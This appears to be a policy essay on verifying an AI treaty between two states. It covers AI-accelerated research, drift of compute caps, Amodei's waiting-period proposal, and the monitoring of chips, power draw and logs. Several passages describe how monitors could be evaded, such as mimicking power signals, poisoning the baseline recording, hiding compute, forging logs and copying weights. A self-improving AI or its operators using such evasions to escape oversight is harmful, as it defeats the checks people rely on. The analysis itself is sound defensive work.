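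A better algorithm may be a few lines of code. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to a single design change, the move from an older type of network to the transformer, on which current frontier models are based. An inspector who counted operations would not have noticed when someone had that idea. Researchers need compute to test ideas, but they can try many in small runs. The evidence comes later, when a permitted training run produces a much better model than the run's size would suggest.

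Developers can also improve a system without changing its weights by giving the model better tools, such as a memory, permission to run code, or other copies of itself to delegate to. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer contributed began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting lines for an engineer to copy. The models were improving too, so the increase was not due to the tools alone. Inspectors could not detect a change like this from a fingerprint of the weights, but they could detect it from software records and lists of permissions if X let them read these.

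Finally, the same model with the same tools can do more if it is given more computation at the time of use, to reason for longer or to make many attempts and keep the best. The amount used varies widely even within OpenAI. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher there was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents, while researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. An inspector could see from the power consumption that X's chips were busy, but not whether they were being used to serve customers or to design a successor. Some of this work could also happen elsewhere. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. A copy might therefore work on a cluster too small to require registration under the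 MIRI draft treaty.

### How much AI research AI already does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agent work for every workday of their own. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Its staff still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and the company admits that it does not yet know how to get all the way to self-improvement safely.

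As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted. The typical engineer was contributing eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Anthropic also had Claude agents do safety research on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between what the weak supervisor achieved alone and what the strong model could do with proper training. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

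Claude is weaker at judging what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 cases where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and its best model proposed a better next step in 64% of them. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, Claude models did better only about 20% of the time.

Y cannot learn from any of this how fast X's system is changing. METR tried to measure this for Anthropic in an 11-week investigation, using internal data and about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and it found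 no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. If the central estimate is right, a system inspected on a timetable designed for the old pace already changes about twice as much between visits.

A treaty might respond by freezing the number of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating even then, with no new chips or researchers. In his model, this requires two things to happen together. AI must take over a growing share of research tasks, because otherwise the tasks that only people can do will hold back progress. AI must also come to need less compute for the tasks it has already taken over, because otherwise the fixed stock of chips will be spread ever more thinly.

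Tadepalli's estimate for the second condition is close to the threshold of one. He divides the growth rate of efficiency (0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale) by the growth rate of research staff (0.86) and gets 1.07. Progress speeds up if the ratio is above one, because each round of research yields more than enough to sustain the next, and slows down if it is below. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the data don't settle whether the ratio for AI is above one. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, though he warns that this figure is not the probability of such an explosion. His model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which a treaty would restrict, so a freeze might work better than his result suggests.

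### How far a fixed limit drifts

Compute limits restrict the number of operations used in training, but the danger depends on what those operations achieve. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, then two years after states sign the treaty, a training run at the fixed limit would produce a model that would have needed eight times as much compute at signing.

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency had risen 22,000-fold in a decade, which means it doubled about every eight months. Tadepalli's figure from October 2026, which pools four estimates, implies a slightly slower doubling, every nine months. At that rate, a fixed cap would permit 6.3 times the effective training after two years. But the range he considers plausible is very wide, and his main source measures how cheaply models run, whereas a cap applies to training. For training, *From AGI to ASI* (2026)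 cites an estimate that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. Barnett found published estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Per year | Doubling time | Effective training under a fixed cap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-month doubling | 2.8× | 8 months | 8× |
| Tadepalli, central | 2.5× | 9 months | 6.3× |
| Tadepalli, low end | 1.5× | 20 months | 2.3× |
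| Tadepalli, high end | 7.5× | 4 months | 57× |
| Cited in *From AGI to ASI* | 6× | 5 months | 36× |
| Barnett, high end | 60× | 2 months | 3,600× |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes between needing less compute to match an old result and getting more capability from the same compute. The estimates in the table measure the first, but a body that enforces a cap needs to know the second. The two can differ because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, efficiency at 10^16 FLOP may have risen only 20-fold in ten years, which would be a drift of 1.8 times in two years. The MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred million times larger, so the faster rates are probably a better guide to it.

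That bias towards large runs might not last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were scaling up at the time. A long-term limit on compute might lead researchers (or an AI system improving itself on fixed hardware) to look for ways to get more out of small runs, and any they found would undermine the limit.

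All these rates also describe past progress. If help from AI doubled the speed of efficiency gains, the two-year multiple would be squared, so Tadepalli's 6.3 would become about 40. METR's doubling covers model capability as a whole, so this is more an illustration of the stakes than a forecast.

### Three ways to keep up

The simplest remedy is to lower the cap on a schedule. Using Tadepalli's central estimate, the draft treaty's 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.6 × 10^23 after two years. State X's data centre would pass the new limit in a little over an hour, instead of seven. But the states would have to guess the rate in advance. If they planned for Tadepalli's rate and the true rate was sixfold a year, the cap would be almost six times too high after two years. If they overestimated the rate, they would forbid harmless work. A falling cap would also come to cover universities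 and small companies, and inspectors would have to register their computers too. The cap fails once someone can train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a method.

Rules could instead be triggered by what a system can do. Such a trigger does not go out of date as algorithms improve, but a developer has to build the system before anyone can measure it, and the measurement may be too vague to enforce. Anthropic reported publicly in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR read the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR later judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning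 threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold too.

These parties were friendly and were looking at much the same evidence. State X and State Y would have far more reason to disagree, especially if the answer determined whether X had to stop. They could also set the trigger at the wrong point. In May, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A trigger set at full automation would go off too late.

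The most direct option is to require a new approval for each new version, but this slows development. If X produced a new version every 30 days and then had to wait for a review as long as METR's 11 weeks, each cycle would take 107 days, which X would accept only if its rivals did the same. If X did not have to wait, it would have replaced the version under review two or three times before the reviewers finished.

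States would also have to agree on what counts as a new version. If every software update counted, inspectors would have more updates than they could review, but if only new weights did, X could improve its system through better tools or more computation and keep its approval. A workable rule would probably approve a set of weights together with limits on its tools, permissions and computing power, and require a fresh review when X wanted to exceed any of them. Inspectors would then have to monitor all of those limits continuously, which is much more intrusive than checking a fingerprint.

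### What theory rules out

Some computer scientists argue that no amount of checking could be enough. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, base their case on undecidability, the existence of questions that no program can answer correctly in every case. The classic example is Alan Turing's result of 1936: no program can tell, for every program and input, whether it will eventually halt. The argument about AI runs roughly as follows:

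1. Suppose there were a perfect checker that could tell, for any program at all, whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any harmless program P, and write a new program that first runs P and then, if P finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if P halts, so the checker's verdict would tell us whether P halts.
4. Since we could do this for any P, the checker would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. So the perfect checker cannot exist.

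The undecidability proof is sound, but it concerns arbitrary programs, which nobody has to approve. A program that counts to ten and stops plainly halts, and an engineer can write much larger programs in a style that makes their behaviour provable. Despite undecidability, an inspectorate could approve only systems that came with a proof of safety and reject all others, including some that were in fact safe.

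A checker this strict would reject State X's AI, along with every other frontier model today, because the AI is a vast set of numbers produced by training and nobody designed it to be proved safe. Whether states could accept that is a political question that the theorem does not address.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) examined a different difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They imagined a system that takes an action only if it can prove the action is safe, and that could build a successor with the same rule and the same logic. The system cannot predict everything a cleverer successor will do, so it would need to prove in general that any action the successor proves safe is safe.

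A theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents a system from proving that everything its successor proves in the same logic is true. A consistent logic that can express basic arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. If it could prove this for every statement, it could prove it for "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it could then prove that 0 = 1. A system can safely trust a successor that reasons in a weaker logic, but then each generation's logic is weaker than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered partial ways round the problem without claiming to have solved it.

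Current AI models do not act on formal proofs, so the obstacle does not apply to them directly. It also concerns a system's trust in its own successors, which a joint body would judge from outside. Human inspectors, or a separate checker, can examine each successor without accepting all of its reasoning. The result counts most against having the body approve X's system once and then let that system approve its own successors.

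### Proofs that both states could check

Proof would suit states that distrust each other, because a proof can be checked mechanically even though finding it may be very hard. X could find the proof and give it to Y, which could check it on its own computers without having to trust X's engineers. Re-approval would also take much less work, since each new version would come with a new proof and would not run if that proof failed the check.

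*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out three things that a guarantee of an AI's safety would require. The first is a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. The second is a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The third is a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. Because the world is uncertain, the guarantee may be a bound on the probability that the AI violates the specification.

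Until recently, the labour of writing proofs was a strong objection to relying on them. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) reported a proof that the core of an operating system was correct. The core had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took around 200,000 lines. A self-improving AI system would have needed a new, far larger proof every few weeks.

AI has greatly weakened this objection. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*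 (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed the result with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Because computers did the checking, nobody had to read all 17 million lines or take Anthropic's word for the result. If X could state what it wanted to prove about its system, the length of the proof might no longer be the main problem.

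But the Riemann hypothesis is a short, exact statement that mathematicians can understand without a proof. Nobody has yet written a formal specification of "under human control". A specification would have to define what it means for people to understand a system well enough to correct it, and distinguish an operator who freely decides to let the system continue from one whom the system has misled. Its definition of "stop" would have to cover every copy of the system, so the world model would need to include computers outside X's data centre and thieves who might run stolen copies on them. Researchers also cannot say which patterns in a network's numbers amount to an intention to resist. X and Y might specify and prove a simpler property, but that would not prove that the system is under human control.

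Proofs about the equipment around the model are a more realistic goal. X might prove that a stop command reaches every chip in the building within a minute, or that no program can alter the training code without two people's approval. These are claims about ordinary software, much like those that Klein and colleagues proved. If such a proof assumes nothing about the weights, it also stays valid when X replaces the model. The proof would still assume that the hardware works as described and that the AI does not persuade two people to approve a change.

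### Amodei's speed limit

Since neither proof nor testing can yet keep pace, one alternative is to slow the system down. At the end of November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined American legislation for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever a frontier model started training or internal use, as well as before release.
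- The government or licensed testers would examine models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models that passed certain capability thresholds could not go into training or use without matching gains in safety and security.

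Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the difference between the two waiting periods as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei describes these steps as experiments and does not promise to continue them permanently.

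The wait would give inspectors time before the newest model began shaping its successor. A review like METR's 11-week one would fit within 90 days, but 14 days would allow only something like METR's brief look at Claude Mythos 5.1.

A long wait slows progress a little at today's pace and much more in the runaway case that Amodei is worried about. Suppose a new model makes research twice as fast as the old one, and a company would need 180 days to build the next generation with the new model's help. If the company has to use the old model for the first 75 days, it finishes in about 218 days, or 21% later. A 14-day wait would delay it by only a week. But if the next generation would take just 30 days with the new model's help, the company would finish it with the old model in 60 days, before the 75-day wait ended, so the rule would halve its speed.

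Amodei's proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain (Axios, December 2026, *AI leaders beg*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had made a related complaint about Amodei's first essay in September. He agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, particularly under the leading company's guidance. The November plan partly addresses Karpf's objection, since government-backed testers could block a company's training, but Sacks's objection remains because rules that the leading company can afford may still hold back its rivals.

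Other critics would find the plan too weak. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. The wait he proposes begins only after a company has trained the more capable model. Barnett argues that governments should prevent the training of any model that could automate AI research, because once one exists they cannot verify that its owner has deleted every copy. In Barnett's view, 90 days of restraint with such a model would not remove the main danger.

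The wait would also be hard to define. Lorica asks what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. Anthropic's version exempts safety work, but some safety work, such as research on making a model follow instructions more reliably, also makes the model more useful and perhaps better at building its successor. A company under pressure could describe much of its research as safety work.

The difficulty is even greater for State Y. Amodei's plan would be American law, with American inspectors, and gives other states no way to check it. If both states adopted the same rule, Y would need to know that X was not using a finished model for a particular purpose during a particular few weeks. X could break the rule without training anything or connecting more chips, so Y could detect the breach only by learning what jobs X's existing chips were running.

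## Whether inspectors can see enough without learning secrets

State Y could find out exactly what State X's chips were doing by reading the code, data and model weights in X's data centre. X would refuse, because Y could then copy X's most valuable model. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a few agreed facts about the computing while keeping everything else hidden.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even at short notice. Most of the methods they describe need years of research first, but they think inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more physical access. A joint body that started soon would therefore need its most intrusive inspections when protection against spies was weakest.

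### Counting chips

The simplest check needs no new technology. X declares its chips, inspectors visit and count them, and security cameras then show whether any leave the building.

Chips could also report their own location. Servers at known places send a chip a message and time its reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Y learns roughly where the chip is but nothing about its work. The chip signs each reply with a secret key so no other device can answer for it. But Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

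Chips that X has not declared are harder to find. Scher and Thiergart would record each new chip at the factory and track it from then on, which they consider more reliable than searching for secret data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, so inspectors need not look at every one.

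Neither method accounts for chips sold before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly a million to remain unaccounted for, ten times as many as X has declared.

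Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that chips already get past existing controls. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, alleging that they had misled the sellers about where the servers were going. Under export controls, the seller's government tries to stop willing buyers abroad. Fewer chips might get past a treaty that the buyers' government had also signed, but the treaty would do nothing about the chips that have already gone missing.

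### Hidden sites

The main sign of a large data centre is its cooling equipment. The descriptions below come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who measure size in Nvidia H100 chips. The last two columns assume that the chips run as fast and as efficiently as those in State X's data centre. The MIRI draft treaty sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP.

| Chips at the site | What an observer could notice | FLOP in ninety days | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
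|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very difficult to conceal | 3.1 × 10^26 | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 3.1 × 10^24 | 29 days |
| 100 | Fits inside a 12-metre container | 3.1 × 10^23 | 290 days |

In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. This is a single study with very few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the owners were not trying to hide these sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 chips or even 100,000.

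Electricity records help inspectors find the largest data centres. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres in the world draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses each use about that much power too.

How much a hidden site matters depends on what the treaty forbids. X could break the MIRI cap within a month in a building that looked like a small hospital. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP. Even with 100,000 hidden chips, reaching that threshold would take about 290 days. A higher cap is therefore easier to enforce, but it gives less protection, and better algorithms will let developers train more capable models under any fixed cap over time.

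### Watching the chips work

Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to find out what they are used for. Chips draw electricity in different patterns when training a model than when running one, and a sensor clamped around a power cable can detect the difference without reading any data.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one Nvidia H200 chip running a small model with 168 million weights. Kimpson recorded the chip's supply current during permitted work, such as answering prompts or sitting idle, and fitted a program to flag anything that looked different. Although the program was fitted without any examples of training, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

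At the same rate, X's data centre, with 100,000 chips, would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A single alarm is too little evidence to establish that rate. Inspectors could combine readings from many chips, but somebody would have to show that this works.

The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work, which inspectors would have to make on X's chips with X's software. When Kimpson slipped 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training entirely. It stayed quiet during permitted work and still caught ordinary training, so the obvious test would not have exposed the fault. An honest mistake can have the same effect. In another trial, Kimpson used recordings of an idle chip to set the threshold but left them out of the examples of permitted work that the program learned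 from, and the monitor missed all 188 bursts.

Other researchers have taught programs to recognise training directly. Kimpson reports that two such studies in 2026 reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but some unfamiliar disguises cut detection to 48% in the first and 43% in the second. A second test in the first study brought detection back to at least 98%. Kimpson's own trial did not include an opponent who studied the monitor and adapted to it, as a state would.

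Dodge and Hochberg raise a more basic objection, in a section they say an AI model largely wrote. They argue that a single model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". The trials overcome this objection for training, which leaves a physical trace. They don't show that inspectors could distinguish two uses of one model, such as answering customers and writing training code for its successor.

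Network traffic carries more detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes routing everything that enters or leaves a data centre through a gateway, which so far exists only as a schematic design. The gateway would record the time and a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data changes but can't be used to reconstruct the data. X could later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic.

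The chips could also keep the records themselves. Under a method called attestation, a chip signs a statement of which code it ran on which data. This would give inspectors the clearest view, provided the statement is accurate. Y has little reason to assume that it is if a company in X designed the chip.

### Re-running the log

To find out whether X's account of its work is true, inspectors can repeat some of it:

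1. X logs its work in segments and saves the state of the model at the start and end of each.
2. X gives Y a hash of the whole log, so that it cannot change the log later without Y noticing.
3. Inspectors choose segments at random.
4. A data centre that both states trust runs those segments again from the saved starting points.
5. Inspectors learn whether each result matches closely enough.

If 1% of the logged segments are false and inspectors re-run 300, they have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of picking at least one false segment. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would have to re-run about 3,000 segments to get back to 95%. These figures assume that X cannot predict which segments inspectors will pick, and that a re-run always exposes a false segment and never makes an honest one look false.

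The checks require relatively few resources. If X divided ninety days of work into 100,000 equal segments, a trusted data centre with 1,000 similar chips could repeat 300 of them, or 0.3% of the computing, in 27 days. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data from a model's everyday use would add about 0.01% to the cost of running it.

But X could leave work out of the log without falsifying any entries. If X hides 5% of the 3.1 × 10^26 operations that its chips perform in ninety days, about 1.6 × 10^25 go unrecorded, which is 16 times the MIRI cap. X might do this by running its chips at 42% efficiency and declaring 40%. Every logged segment would be genuine, so inspectors could re-run the entire log without finding anything wrong.

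To catch this, Y has to measure the chips' total computing and compare it with the log. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting and admit there is no simple way to do it from outside. A chip's efficiency can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task and how well engineers have set it up. To be sure X had hidden less than 10^24 operations over the ninety days, Y would have to account for 99.7% of the total. Baker and colleagues think their external sensors and taps suit agreements under which a small undeclared share does little harm. But at a site this large, even a small undeclared share could exceed the MIRI cap.

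X could also forge a log that would pass most random checks, perhaps by splicing together the records of two separate training runs so that only the segment at the join is false. If one segment in 100,000 is false, a random sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues would therefore add tests that take little compute and cover every segment, such as checking whether the weights jump abruptly. They would also have X start from random weights and take its training data in a random order, with some way for inspectors to confirm that both were random. This makes it much harder to start with a finished model and construct a false history for it. Random ordering is impossible, though, when a model produces its own training data as it learns, as X's system sometimes does.

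Even an honest re-run may not match exactly, because chips round numbers and may add them up in a different order each time. Baker and colleagues think engineers can remove these differences when a model is being used rather than trained. For training, inspectors may have to accept small mismatches, which a forger could exploit.

### Six layers and their weak points

Baker and colleagues combine these methods with others into six layers. Each layer, if fully built, is meant to check that X's declarations are true, that the declared work follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no large data centres are hidden.

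| Layer | What it looks for | How X could defeat it | Readiness and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Jobs or test results that differ from the declaration | Exploit a flaw, or have the maker build one in | Present features are probably hackable; replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion |
| Network taps | Traffic that the declared work does not explain | Encrypt the traffic, or keep the work where the taps cannot see it | Taps between servers are feasible sooner; taps on every chip need redesigned hardware |
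| Sensors for power and similar signals | More computing than X declared | Imitate the expected signal, or exaggerate the declared work | Inspectors could fit them to existing chips, but might need millions; interpreting them is an unsolved problem |
| Whistleblower programmes | Breaches that staff know about | Use a small, loyal and closely watched team | Could start soon at low cost; effectiveness unclear |
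| Interviews | Contradictions between staff members' accounts | Rehearse the lies | Could start soon at low cost; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Any breach, including hidden sites | Counter-intelligence | Already exists; other states may find the results hard to check |

Security features in chips have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's, despite its high security certification, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in comparable products from itself and its competitor AMD. Few people were working on the problem. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on one kind of tamper-resistant monitoring device, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms in general.

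The methods that rely on people could start much earlier. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Anyone on a project of that size might talk to inspectors, but X might watch its staff closely. Baker and colleagues suggest that X regularly send many employees to an office that the inspectors secure, for visits of equal length, so that X couldn't tell who had reported something. Inspectors could also ask employees to check whether the declarations about their own work are true.

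This protection weakens as AI takes over more of the work. If X's system writes the code, produces the data and grades the results, far fewer people know what it is building. Baker and colleagues mention training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. But Y would then be relying on the honesty of the system whose control it was trying to check, and X's staff could remove the training.

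If each of the six layers had only a 50% chance of catching a breach and they worked independently, X would escape all six less than 2% of the time. But one small, loyal team could defeat the whistleblower programme, the interviews and much of the human intelligence together. If those three count as one layer, the figure rises to about 6%. The layers must also cover every route, because X will look for the weakest point. An excellent system for checking declared data centres does little good if X can do the forbidden work in a hidden one.

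### Access that reassures also exposes

Each of these layers reveals something to Y that X would prefer to hide. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this conflict to explain why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises their argument, a state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war.

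Suppose the access X gives inspectors is measured on a scale from zero to ten. Y needs at least six to feel safe, and X will accept no more than four. They cannot agree, even if both would prefer a verified limit to a race. A sensor that reveals more about compliance might lower Y's minimum to four. But if it also reveals more secrets, X's maximum might fall to two, leaving the gap as wide as before.

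The problem is worst when states cannot see enough from a distance, and when permitted and forbidden work go on in the same building. Daley draws on Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large and fixed, and little else looks like one, whereas a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. An AI data centre falls between the two, because it is easy to see from outside but its chips may serve customers, scientists and spies. Inspectors who measured how X connected and used its chips could learn how fast X could mobilise them in an emergency, where its bottlenecks were, and how its best laboratory organised its work.

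This conflict is the first of three warnings that Daley takes from arms control. The second is that better monitoring can also make spying easier. A series of harmless-looking reports that X's chips were complying might show how often its laboratory ran big experiments. Records of outages might show how reliable its computing was. Y could combine both with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers, and could keep the data until it had a better AI to analyse them. X therefore has to consider what Y might work out years later as well as now.

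Daley's third warning, drawn from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, is that governments decide politically how much verification is enough. Engineers might tell Y that they could detect 5% of X's computing going missing but not 0.3%, and Y would still have to decide whether that is acceptable. Opponents of a treaty can present every conceivable way of cheating as proof that the treaty can't be verified, as some did in the debates over a nuclear test ban.

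Daley's central claim is that in AI these problems make one another worse, and that even progress on one can aggravate another. X restricts access because it fears espionage. This leaves Y with more doubt, which its domestic critics use to demand a higher standard. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes X more afraid. Better AI speeds up this cycle because it can find both violations and secrets.

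The argument is persuasive as a warning, but it describes a tendency without establishing how strong it is. A sensor that helped Y a great deal and exposed X only slightly would still make agreement easier. Daley accepts that careful design can slow the cycle, and proposes what he calls filterability, meaning that X should be able to check for itself what each monitoring channel collected, kept and passed on. He also wants both states to test the methods together in short rounds before their negotiating positions harden, with a trusted panel to judge claims about how easily a state could cheat. Dodge and Hochberg would not attempt such monitoring, arguing that past treaties limited what the United States could learn about the regulated kinds of weapon, while a rival willing to cheat learned more about them. They want the United States to use its hold over the chip supply to deny China the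 technology.

### What a yes or no gives away

An information barrier would ease the conflict by letting a machine examine the secret and show the inspector only an agreed answer. One version, called confidential computing, uses a protected part of the chip. X supplies its model in encrypted form and Y supplies its test. The chip runs only a program that both have approved, and it signs the result. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the software group OpenMined, but they expect that skilled attackers could break today's versions.

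In the other version, a trusted data centre re-runs X's log. Y supplies the machines and guards them against tampering. X controls what leaves the building, including radio signals and anything the operators carry out. The data centre takes in X's code and weights and returns a message such as "this segment matches".

Such a barrier protects a model's weights very well. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits. If Y received one yes-or-no answer a minute and each answer revealed one bit of the model, stealing the whole model would take about 30 million years. Other secrets are much smaller. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility among a million, and a single question might be enough to reveal whether X had started training a new model this month.

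X could insist on approving every question in advance, but it could then prepare its systems to pass. If Y kept the questions secret, X would have to worry about what they were for. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much information the tests can reveal, or letting an AI inspector design new tests as it goes and wiping its memory afterwards, though both states would have to trust that AI.

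Cryptographers can also construct zero-knowledge proofs, which, under stated assumptions, convince Y that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Daley points out that this guarantee covers only the exchange itself. The answer still gives Y information, and the guarantee doesn't limit what Y can infer by combining it with other intelligence. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work across a whole inspection system against a determined state.

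Somebody also has to build the barrier. Y fears that it will report false results, and X fears that it contains a hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues propose that both states agree on a simple, open design, watch the devices being made, and take apart a random sample. This is feasible for a power sensor but far more difficult for an advanced chip, which may have a hundred layers of microscopic circuits.

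### Distributed training and copied weights

X might spread its chips across several small sites instead of one large one. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. Twenty such groups would have as many chips as X's declared data centre. A treaty that exempted sites of around 5,000 chips would leave these groups uninspected, so inspectors might have to monitor sites that small.

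Groups of chips that train one model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights. Scher and Thiergart see promise in restricting the connections so that, for example, 128 chips can communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside world. Suppose the model has a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, and the outside connection carries 400 kilobytes a second. That is enough to send text to many users, but one full exchange of updates would take 58 days. If X found a way to compress the updates a thousandfold, an exchange would take about 83 minutes. A slow distributed run might then become possible, so the limit would need a wide margin.

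Inspectors could enforce such a limit without seeing any of X's code, which makes it one of the least intrusive measures available. But it would only separate training from use. X's AI could still help to design its successor, because code, experimental results and training examples are mostly text, which can be sent over a slow connection.

The slow line would also make it harder to steal the weights over the network, since copying them would take the same 58 days. It would not stop an insider with a portable drive, and in 2024 a drive large enough to hold the whole model cost about $90.

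Once a copy has left, most of the six layers are of little use. Baker and colleagues designed them for thousands of chips working for months, and a stolen model can run on far fewer. A small operation involves few potential whistleblowers, and its power use falls within the sensors' margin of error. Only the network taps and the chips' security features might help, by keeping the weights encrypted so that no unmonitored chip could use them. Scher and Thiergart likewise hope to keep the weights inside a closely watched data centre. Neither approach can deal with copies that X made before the inspectors arrived.

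### What Y could conclude about control

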